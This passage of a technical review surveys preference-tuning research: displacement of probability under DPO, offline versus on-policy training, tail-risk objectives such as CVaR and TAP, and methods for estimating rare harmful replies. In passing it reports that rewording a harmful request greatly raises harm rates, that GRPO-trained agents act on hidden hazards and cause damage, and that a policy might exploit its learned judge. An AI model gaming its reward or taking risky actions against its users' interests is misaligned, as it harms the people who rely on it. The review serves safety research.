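To test the score, they used it to rank pairs from two general preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, preferred responses always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict displacement.

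For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss on the full dataset also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. DPO on a separate set of human-labeled responses from many different models also caused no displacement.

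Filtering favors pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so it concentrates training on cases where the harmful response is in the data. This works when a model complies with a fifth or a quarter of unsafe requests. If it complied one time in a million, only about one pair in 500,000 would contain both kinds of response, and filtering would have almost nothing to keep. Even in this experiment, refusals fell again when filtering kept much more than 15% of the pairs.

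### The push against rejected responses

Several papers attribute displacement to the way training lowers the rejected response's probability. Yan and colleagues calculate that the loss is more sensitive to this probability than to the preferred response's by a factor of $\pi(y^+)/\pi(y^-)$, which grows as training succeeds.

That factor overstates the imbalance, because networks adjust scores rather than probabilities. DPO pushes the log-probabilities of the two responses equally hard in opposite directions. The imbalance appears in the token scores, where the push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability. A preferred token with a probability of 0.8 gets a push of 0.2, while a rejected token at 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) reports that displacement gets worse after longer supervised fine-tuning, and this imbalance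 helps explain why.

Ren and Sutherland also describe where the probability goes, in what they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. Here is one such step, with a step size of one:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's favorite | 70% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 14% |
| Third | 5% | 3.0% |
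| Fourth | 4% | 2.4% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token loses less than one percentage point of probability, but the most likely token gains ten, nearly all from the other tokens. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, training toward the preferred token cancels this side effect. After the two responses diverge, training lowers the probability of the rejected response without this offset. If the rejected text is an unusual harmful reply, the most likely continuation after its first few words may well be a more typical harmful reply.

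Ren and Sutherland looked for this in six models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, training on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the preferred and rejected responses, along with rephrasings, unrelated answers and random sentences. During DPO, nearly everything they tracked became less likely. The exception was the sequence formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. In one run, its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, making it about $e^{50}$ times as likely. The model would not write this sequence as a response, because each token is predicted from the preferred response's earlier words rather than from the sequence's own earlier tokens. The increase does show that the model became much more confident in the tokens it already ranked highest.

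Responses left out of the training data can gain probability even when preferred responses gain it too. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not a preferred one. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer also gained. The experiment used only one prompt, but it is a clear case of this effect.

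### Losses that resist displacement

Pipano and colleagues attribute the drop in seen responses' probability to the penalty function $f$ behind the loss. The loss stays the same even if the penalty covers only the seen responses. If some unseen response earns at least as much reward as any seen one, the best policy under that narrower penalty gives each seen response a probability ratio no higher than the value where $f$ is smallest. That value is 0.37 for DPO's KL penalty and 0.57 for χPO's. They call a loss displacement-resistant if the value is at least 1, as it is for SquaredPO.

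They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with each loss, and GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the untuned model:

| Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less of it. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. Their displacement measurements cover only the preferred responses, so they don't show which responses gained probability.

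*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss so that lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce it only by a limited amount. The new loss replaces that response's probability under the policy with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, giving the policy a weight of $\lambda$. For a single pair, if the loss never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. This prevents the worst displacement, but like other constraints on single data responses, it places no real limit on the probability of unseen text when responses are long.

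Ren and Sutherland propose training the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, which makes the rejected ones less unlikely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the standard model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. For safety data, this would mean first teaching the model to produce the harmful responses, then relying on DPO to undo that training completely.

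Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering discards useful information in similar pairs. Their method makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into an update. The method improved win rates on several model families, but they say only that their measurements of individual pairs are "consistent with" less displacement.

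### Falling probabilities and better answers

Displacement often does no harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models on general tasks, which suggests that probability often goes to responses of similar quality. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two similar losses at six settings each. It compared the probability of preferred responses with how well each model's own answers scored against those of GPT-3.5 and other models.

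Models that gave the preferred responses a higher probability did not reliably write better answers. They tended to recall facts better, but models that gave these responses a slightly lower probability wrote more varied answers and did better on new prompts. A dataset contains only one or two of the many good answers to each prompt, so a model that reproduces them less often may have learned to write other good ones.

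Shi and colleagues also found two warning signs that displacement has gone too far. First, the model's ten most likely next tokens lose total probability, which makes its output more random. Second, probability becomes more concentrated within those ten, which suggests that tokens outside the preferred response are starting to dominate. Both signs take little compute to monitor, but they concern common tokens. The tests of answer quality also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 75% of the probability, and this sampling would almost never produce a rare harmful response.

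### Effects on very rare responses

The two mechanisms can change the probability of a very rare harmful response in opposite directions. In the squeezing example, a token with a probability of one in a million would drop to about 0.6 in a million, and every other uncommon token would also lose probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes an extreme version called "valley collapse", in which responses that were already unlikely lose probability especially fast. In the "No" over "Never" example, however, a "Yes" that started at one in a million would rise to about 59 in a million. The experiments don't establish which effect is stronger for rare harms.

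The refusal experiment can't settle this, because both models complied with about a fifth or a quarter of the requests before training. Such a test would not detect a sixtyfold increase from one in a million.

Researchers could instead write a set of harmful responses in advance and track their log-probabilities through training, as Ren and Sutherland did with other texts. This would show whether DPO makes those texts more or less likely, but not what happens to their many variants.

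## Experiments comparing offline, on-policy and tail-weighted training

Tracking a few texts through offline training shows where some of the probability goes, but not whether another training method would do better. To test that, researchers compare whole training runs that differ in where the responses come from or in how heavily the worst responses count.

### Safety on SafeRLHF

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks each response as safe or unsafe and ranks the responses in each pair separately for helpfulness and safety. They trained models to prefer the more helpful response if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They scored the results with the dataset's official evaluation models, which they did not use in training.

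| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
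| Iterated DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Much of DPO's improvement came from data choice alone. Matching the starting model to the dataset and filtering the pairs raised the safety rate by 40 points without any new samples. Every pair left after filtering compared a safe response with an unsafe one. This fits the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which training on pairs of two refusals made the model refuse less often. But models with safety rates near 100% can still differ greatly in how often they respond unsafely. Filtered DPO gave unsafe responses 4.2% of the time, roughly 40 times as often as iterated DPO (0.1%).

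Iterated DPO is online DPO with a learned reward model as the labeler. The responses in round 1 came from the model before any DPO, so they were offline data. In round 2 they came from the model that round 1 produced, and unsafe responses fell from 13.3% to 0.3%. The fresh samples may have caused the drop, but each round also added training and used the latest model as its reference, which lets the policy drift further.

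The safest versions of DPO, filtered and iterated, both scored slightly below the starting model on helpfulness. PPO scored more than four points above it, without the extra fine-tuning on safe responses. With Llama 1, iterated DPO reached a safety rate of 100.0% and PPO 98.6%, but PPO was again much more helpful.

All of these figures are averages, so they don't show whether the remaining unsafe responses are concentrated on a few prompts.

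Xu and colleagues also ran iterated DPO on programming problems, where test cases judge answers almost perfectly. On the CodeContest benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after supervised fine-tuning, none after offline DPO, 3.2% after iterated DPO and 22.4% after PPO. DPO therefore does not always improve on its starting model, even with fresh samples and accurate labels.

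### HyPO and unlabeled samples

HyPO, from Song and colleagues, isolates one benefit of sampling, because the samples it adds to DPO are unlabeled. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs, and then samples responses from the current policy and adds a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)\;\mathrm{sg}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

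The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the expression in brackets as a fixed number. The penalty lowers the probability of a sampled response if tuning has made it more likely than it was under the reference model, and raises it if tuning has made it less likely. On average, the penalty's gradient equals the gradient of the reverse KL. The full gradient has one more term, the average gradient of $\log \pi$ over the policy's own samples, but that term is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

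Song and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The fall in KL is large compared with the variation across each method's three runs. The improvement in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where each method had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one, HyPO also limited the extra drift better than DPO did.

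HyPO had a similar benefit in chat, in experiments that trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On MT-Bench, which scores answers in short conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 30.7% compared with DPO's 28.4%.

HyPO clearly reduces average drift, but 27.1 nats is still far too much for a useful tail guarantee from the KL bound.

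### Repeated rounds of fresh samples

The experiments in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* test the paper's theory that each round of sampling makes the next round more informative. In the more controlled experiment, a Pythia model of about a billion parameters wrote two summaries of each Reddit post, and a reward model chose the better one. On-policy DPO repeated this for five rounds, using the latest policy to write the summaries each time. The offline version made five passes over the pairs from the first round. The researchers repeated both versions five times and used GPT-5 mini to compare the summaries with those of the starting model.

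On-policy DPO made large gains in win rate and reward, while offline DPO stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. Both used the same starting model, labeler and number of passes, so the result is good evidence that sampling from the latest policy helped. But on-policy DPO also trained on five times as many different labeled pairs. An offline run with five times as many pairs from the starting model would show how much of the gain came from using the latest policy rather than from having more data.

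In a chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another reward model supplied the labels. Besides DPO, the researchers tried preference distillation, which trains on the reward model's estimated preference probabilities instead of a single winner for each pair. The untrained model had a length-controlled win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. After training, the rates were:

| Method | Offline, three passes | On-policy, round 1 | On-policy, round 2 | On-policy, round 3 |
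|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

More rounds do not always help. REBEL, an existing method that trains the implicit reward to match differences in a reward model's scores, peaked at 43.8% in round 3 and fell to 42.9% by round 5. In each round, it uses the latest policy as its reference model, so the reward's effect compounds. A version that corrects for this was still improving in round 5.

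These experiments measure average quality, not harm. On-policy training also did not score higher on every benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, offline DPO scored 57.2 and the third on-policy round scored 55.5.

### CVaR training on sampled responses

Risk-averse RLHF, which Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets the tail by sampling responses from the policy, ranking them by reward and updating the policy using the low-reward ones. Liu and colleagues reran this method at several values of α and compared it with their own, risk-conditioned RLHF. Their method replaces the ranking with a small network that predicts the threshold η in the CVaR formula. It also gives α to the policy as an input, so users can adjust a single model's risk aversion.

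The main experiments use a very small model, Pythia-70M. On Safe-RLHF, a learned cost model scored the responses for harmlessness. In another task, the model completed film reviews, and a classifier estimated the probability that each completion was positive. The table gives the CVaR of each score at the 20% and 80% levels:

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positivity, worst 20% | Positivity, worst 80% |
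|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The score on the worst 80% of responses is the closest measure here to a mean. By that measure, training at α = 0.1 was no worse on harmlessness than training at α = 0.9, and 0.10 lower on positivity. The film review result is noisy, with standard deviations of about 0.25 across five runs, but it suggests that training close to the average can hurt the tail. After training at α = 0.9, the worst 80% of reviews were much more positive than before, while the worst 20% were less positive.

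Training at α = 0.1 gave better harmlessness scores at both levels. This is surprising because training at α = 0.9 optimizes almost the same quantity as the worst-80% score and should have an advantage there. Part of the benefit may therefore come from how the small model learns rather than from the difference in training objectives. Liu and colleagues also scored the results with the task's own cost or reward model, so a policy that had learned to exploit that model would look safe. As a check, they used a separate judge, Gemma 4, which almost always rated their model's responses safer than the untrained model's on Safe-RLHF, and about equal to those of models trained for one particular α.

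### Risk measures in preference games

Horwitz and colleagues applied CVaR and entropic risk to the responses that a policy competes against. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades harm at three levels of severity. To test a policy, they compared its responses with those of eight other models. A response won only if a language model judge preferred it and a learned cost model rated it safer. The table gives the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts, with standard deviations:

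| Training objective | Random prompts | Prompts with the most severe violations |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1% ± 12.3 | 57.2% ± 5.7 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8% ± 9.1 | 56.5% ± 5.6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8% ± 9.6 | 56.8% ± 5.4 |
| Entropic risk | 37.1% ± 9.5 | 60.9% ± 4.8 |

The gains on random prompts look substantial, and the overall preference win rate did not fall significantly. However, each result comes from only 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is about 12 prompts. CVaR training made no clear difference on the most severe prompts. The smaller α did worse on random prompts than the larger one, even though the test measured exactly the worst 12.5%.

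This test finds prompts on which a policy often loses, not rare harmful responses to prompts on which it usually does well. They also measured how much scores varied from one response to the next, which is more relevant to those rare responses. The variance was three to five times lower for risk-trained models than for the fine-tuned starting model. However, lower variance doesn't limit how harmful the few remaining bad responses can be.

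### Tail-aware training of agents

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies language model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools that can do things such as delete files. In each task, the user's request is harmless, but acting on it directly sometimes causes serious damage because of a hidden hazard. Checking first usually prevents the damage, but each check slightly reduces the reward.

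The usual method in this comparison is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each request it samples a group of episodes, or complete attempts at the task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each episode's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, $z$, is the episode's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. Tail-aware post-training (TAP) instead uses

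$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}, \qquad \text{advantage}_i = 1 - G\,w_i,$$

where $G$ is the number of episodes in the group. This is an entropic risk measure applied to the standardized rewards, so it has no α. Here is an example with 32 episodes:

| Episode | Number | Reward | GRPO advantage | TAP advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts directly, no harm | 26 | 0.8 | +0.33 | +1.00 |
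| Checks first | 4 | 0.6 | −0.22 | +0.99 |
| Acts directly, causes harm | 2 | −0.7 | −3.81 | −14.92 |

Acting directly has a higher average reward than checking, 0.69 against 0.6. GRPO's advantages add up to +0.9 for the direct episodes and −0.9 for the episodes that check, so it discourages checking. TAP's advantages add up to −4.0 for the direct episodes and +4.0 for the episodes that check, so it encourages checking.

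Dong and colleagues trained three open models on SafeTask, a benchmark they built, where a hazard is present in 12.4% of episodes on average. Fixed rules score each episode, so no learned judge is involved. In the results, harm is the share of episodes with a hazard in which the agent caused damage, and completion is the share of episodes without one in which it finished the task:

| Model | Harm before training | Harm after GRPO | Harm after TAP | Completion after GRPO | Completion after TAP |
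|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

This comparison is the clearest evidence here that a risk measure can affect safety. Both methods used the model's own samples and the same rewards, but training on the average reward made every agent less safe, while TAP made every agent safer. Sampling from the policy is therefore not enough to make an agent safer if the average reward favors taking the risk. Most of these results come from single runs, although the Qwen result for TAP averages three runs.

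Task completion fell by at most about five points. A careful agent had to give up some mean reward, because Dong and colleagues kept only tasks in which acting directly earns 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe approach.

Increasing GRPO's penalty for harm worked less well. With the penalty multiplied by eight, Qwen still caused harm in 94.3% of episodes with a hazard. Standardizing the rewards largely cancels the increase. In the example above, no penalty could lower the harmful episodes' advantage below −3.87.

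Entropic risk on the raw rewards reduced harm only to 71.9% for Qwen and left the other two models less safe than before training. With raw rewards, the extra weight on bad episodes depends on how widely rewards vary within a group, and it shrinks as the policy's behavior becomes more uniform. In the example, the raw version gives a harmful episode about 20 times the weight of a harmless direct one, while the standardized version gives it about 3,900 times the weight.

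After TAP, the Qwen agent still caused damage in about 8% of all episodes, which is far from rare. When Dong and colleagues ran each request 16 times, the agent caused damage at least once for 59.8% of requests.

On another benchmark, CAPE-Bench, TAP lowered Qwen's harm from 31.2% to zero. But Dong and colleagues made the hazard appear in 40% of training episodes and reweighted them to match a true rate of 10%. They also kept only task types in which the untrained model already took the careful approach at least 5% of the time. Developers can oversample a hazard only if they already know what it is.

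### Harms much rarer than the tail

Liu and colleagues trained with α as low as 0.1, and Horwitz and colleagues with α as low as 0.125. At α = 0.1, a harmful response that occurs once in a million samples makes up only one part in 100,000 of the tail.

TAP can give a single terrible episode much more weight, but only after sampling it. Its training on SafeTask used 20,480 episodes per run. If a harm occurred once in a million episodes, a run would have about a 2% chance of sampling it at least once.

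If a learned judge gives a harmful response a high score, that response is not in the tail, and a smaller α would give it even less influence on training.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments holds the risk measure fixed and changes only whether the data are offline or on-policy. HyPO and the repeated rounds of DPO change the source of the responses but don't target the tail. The CVaR and TAP experiments change the objective, but every model in them is trained on samples from its own policy. Ra-DPO applies a risk measure to offline data, but its experiments don't measure rare harm.

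The claim that a risk measure needs on-policy data to control unseen responses currently rests on proofs and has not been tested directly. The five-round summarization experiment could test it with a few changes. Researchers could train both versions with the same CVaR objective and the same number of labeled responses. To study rare harm, they could first train the starting model to give a known harmful response about 1 time in 1,000, then track that response's exact probability in both versions.

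## Measurements of rare harmful responses in finished models

A developer who can't prove that training keeps harmful replies rare can still measure how often the finished model produces them. At a billion replies a day, a harm rate of one in a million means 1,000 harmful replies a day, or 365,000 a year. A billion replies a day is realistic, since ChatGPT alone handles over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to a figure cited in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

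A model that complies with one dangerous request in 1,000 would have this overall rate if one message in 1,000 were dangerous.

### Ten thousand replies to one request

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-tuned open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. They used the plain requests, without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). For each request they took one greedy reply, which uses the most likely token at every step, and then 10,000 random samples. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful reply:

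| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models would look nearly perfect in a test with one reply per request. Such a test could also rank models wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests with 1,000 samples per request.

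A request that produces no harmful replies in 10,000 samples could still have a harm rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, by the statistical rule of three.

These numbers depend heavily on the judge, a fine-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests that never produce a harmful reply would still appear to produce at least one in 10,000 samples. The Olmo result reduces this concern somewhat. If errors were spread evenly over requests, the judge would need to wrongly flag only about 2 harmless replies in 100,000 to produce Olmo's 17.9% through errors alone. But the judge could make more errors on another model's style of refusal, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

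### How the five models were trained

These tails can't be attributed to offline preference data, because all five models had mixed training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of tuning for the family that includes Llama-3.1-8B. In each round, Meta collected new preference data and ran DPO on the latest batches, which is closer to online DPO than to training on one fixed dataset. Meta used a similar recipe for Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model.

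*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes an offline DPO stage with about 150,000 pairs, which covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and logical reasoning. The responses came from the model before DPO, so the pairs were on-policy only at the start of that stage. Qwen's developers then trained the model further with online reinforcement learning. We can therefore learn little from the harmful replies of Qwen2.5-7B about what offline safety pairs would have done.

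Microsoft tuned Phi-4 with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Ai2 followed DPO with reinforcement learning for Olmo-3-7B. Olmo has the lowest rates in the table, but the models also differ in size, training data and safety examples, so its low rates aren't evidence that reinforcement learning in particular reduces harmful responses.

The table also doesn't report harm rates from before preference tuning. A model that now responds harmfully once in 10,000 times may have done so once in ten times before tuning, or once in a million. Researchers would have to test the model on the same requests immediately before and after DPO to measure its effect on rare harmful responses. The test before DPO would also give the reference model's harm rate, which the bounds based on closeness to that model require.

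### Estimates from fewer samples

Taking 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of compute, and it is still too few for harms with a probability of one in a million. Angell and colleagues reduce the compute needed with importance sampling. The same weighting fails on offline data, but here the researchers choose where the samples come from. They use a proposal model, a less safe relative of the finished model that produces harm often.

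Suppose the finished model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times, and the proposal model gives the same harmful replies 10% of the time, in the same proportions. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 0.001. Out of 500 samples from the proposal model, about 50 will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the finished model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

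In this ideal case, the estimate would need over a thousand times fewer samples. In practice the proportions differ, so the weights vary and the estimate is noisier. Angell and colleagues report matching the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They found similar savings for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and the advantage was largest when the behavior was rare.

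The comparison with plain sampling leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful responses, so it provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are much lower than that, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4, which is too low for plain sampling to confirm.

### Coverage of the harmful replies

Testing has the same coverage problem as training. Angell and colleagues construct their proposal distributions to give some probability to every harmful reply the finished model can produce, but that probability can still be far too small.

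Suppose the finished model produces two kinds of harmful reply, each 5 times in 100,000. The proposal produces one kind 10% of the time and the other once in 100,000 times. About 99.5% of the time, 500 samples from the proposal will contain only the common kind. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and we couldn't tell from the samples that anything was missing. In the remaining runs, one reply of the other kind appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 1%, a hundred times too high.

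*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this "under-coverage" and points out that small differences in each token's probability multiply over a long reply. If every token in a 200-token reply is 2% less likely under the proposal than under the finished model, the whole reply is 57 times less likely.

High estimates are therefore stronger evidence than low ones. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If the judge labels responses correctly, an estimate of one in 1,000 shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is above one in 20,000. A low estimate gives no such upper limit unless we know how well the proposal covers the harmful responses. Plain sampling does give an upper limit, so it remains useful even though it needs many samples.

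For safety, underestimating how often a model responds harmfully is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates and can also score methods whose estimates fall to zero. In its tests on small transformers, the method that scored best under equal penalties was often not the best when underestimates were penalized more.

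Yang and colleagues tested their estimator on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. This is impressive for 128 samples per estimate, although the method also has to train a proposal for each event. However, harm is much harder to define than these events, which were things like the appearance of particular tokens that a program can check exactly.

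The weighted ensemble method of Liu and colleagues does not need a separate proposal model. It starts many replies with the finished model, pauses them at intervals, and copies those that seem headed toward harm. If 2 out of 100 partial replies look risky, the method might continue 50 copies of those two and 50 of the other 98. The 50 risky copies share the original two replies' 2% of the total weight, so each counts for 0.04%. If 5 of them end in harm and none of the other replies do, the estimated harm rate is 0.2%.

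Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average no matter how the partial replies are grouped. They can also reuse the same replies if the definition of harm changes. But if none of the original 100 replies begins in a risky way, the method has nothing to copy, so it can also miss harm without warning.

### Small changes in wording

Every estimate so far is for a fixed request. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each. The rephrasing often changed the estimated harm rate by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% after a close paraphrase.

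Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect, so they checked by sampling from the models directly. On a subset of 100 requests, they took 100 samples for each original request and for its worst rewrite, and counted the requests with at least one harmful reply:

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

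A very low harm rate on one wording is therefore weak evidence about the next user who asks for the same thing.

We can also use such estimates to predict the risk from new requests if we treat requests as draws from a distribution. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests have a harm rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new requests include at least one above $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. For instance, if 1% of requests have a harm rate above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 100 new requests include at least one. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewrites and accurately predicted the risk on the other 70%. But a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts, so this mainly tests predictions for new wordings of the same requests.

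The rate of a rare response can depend as much on the prompt distribution as on the model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often artificial prompts, made of tokens chosen at random from a language model's vocabulary, lead to runaway replies of 20,000 tokens or more. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the rate was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are controlled comparisons rather than estimates of what happens in deployment. Runaway replies waste computation more than they cause harm, but a report of a harm rate also needs to specify which prompts the rate refers to.

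### Forecasts from small tests

A deployment receives more requests than a test set contains, so some will be more dangerous than any tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst request will be. For each test request, they compute the probability $p$ of the harmful behavior and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the size of the deployment.

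Suppose that the worst of 100 requests typically has a probability of one in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has one in a million. On this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

| Requests | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
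| 1 million (forecast) | 1.7% |

The test set would look almost perfectly safe, while the forecast for a million requests would be a serious concern.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error across settings was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

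Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, because it can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. A model can word the same dangerous information in many other ways, so this probability usually underestimates the chance of a harmful reply. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues instead sampled replies and checked them for key information. Their predictions of whether the worst request's harm rate would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

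Deployments in these tests had at most about a thousand times as many requests as the test set. Extrapolating from 1,000 requests to a billion would go a thousand times further. The method also assumes that deployment requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, but they did not test this.

### Replaying real conversations

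Developers can make test prompts more realistic by using their own traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's deployment simulation. The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed that model's last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They used the rate of misbehavior in these replacements to predict the rate after release. Their analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

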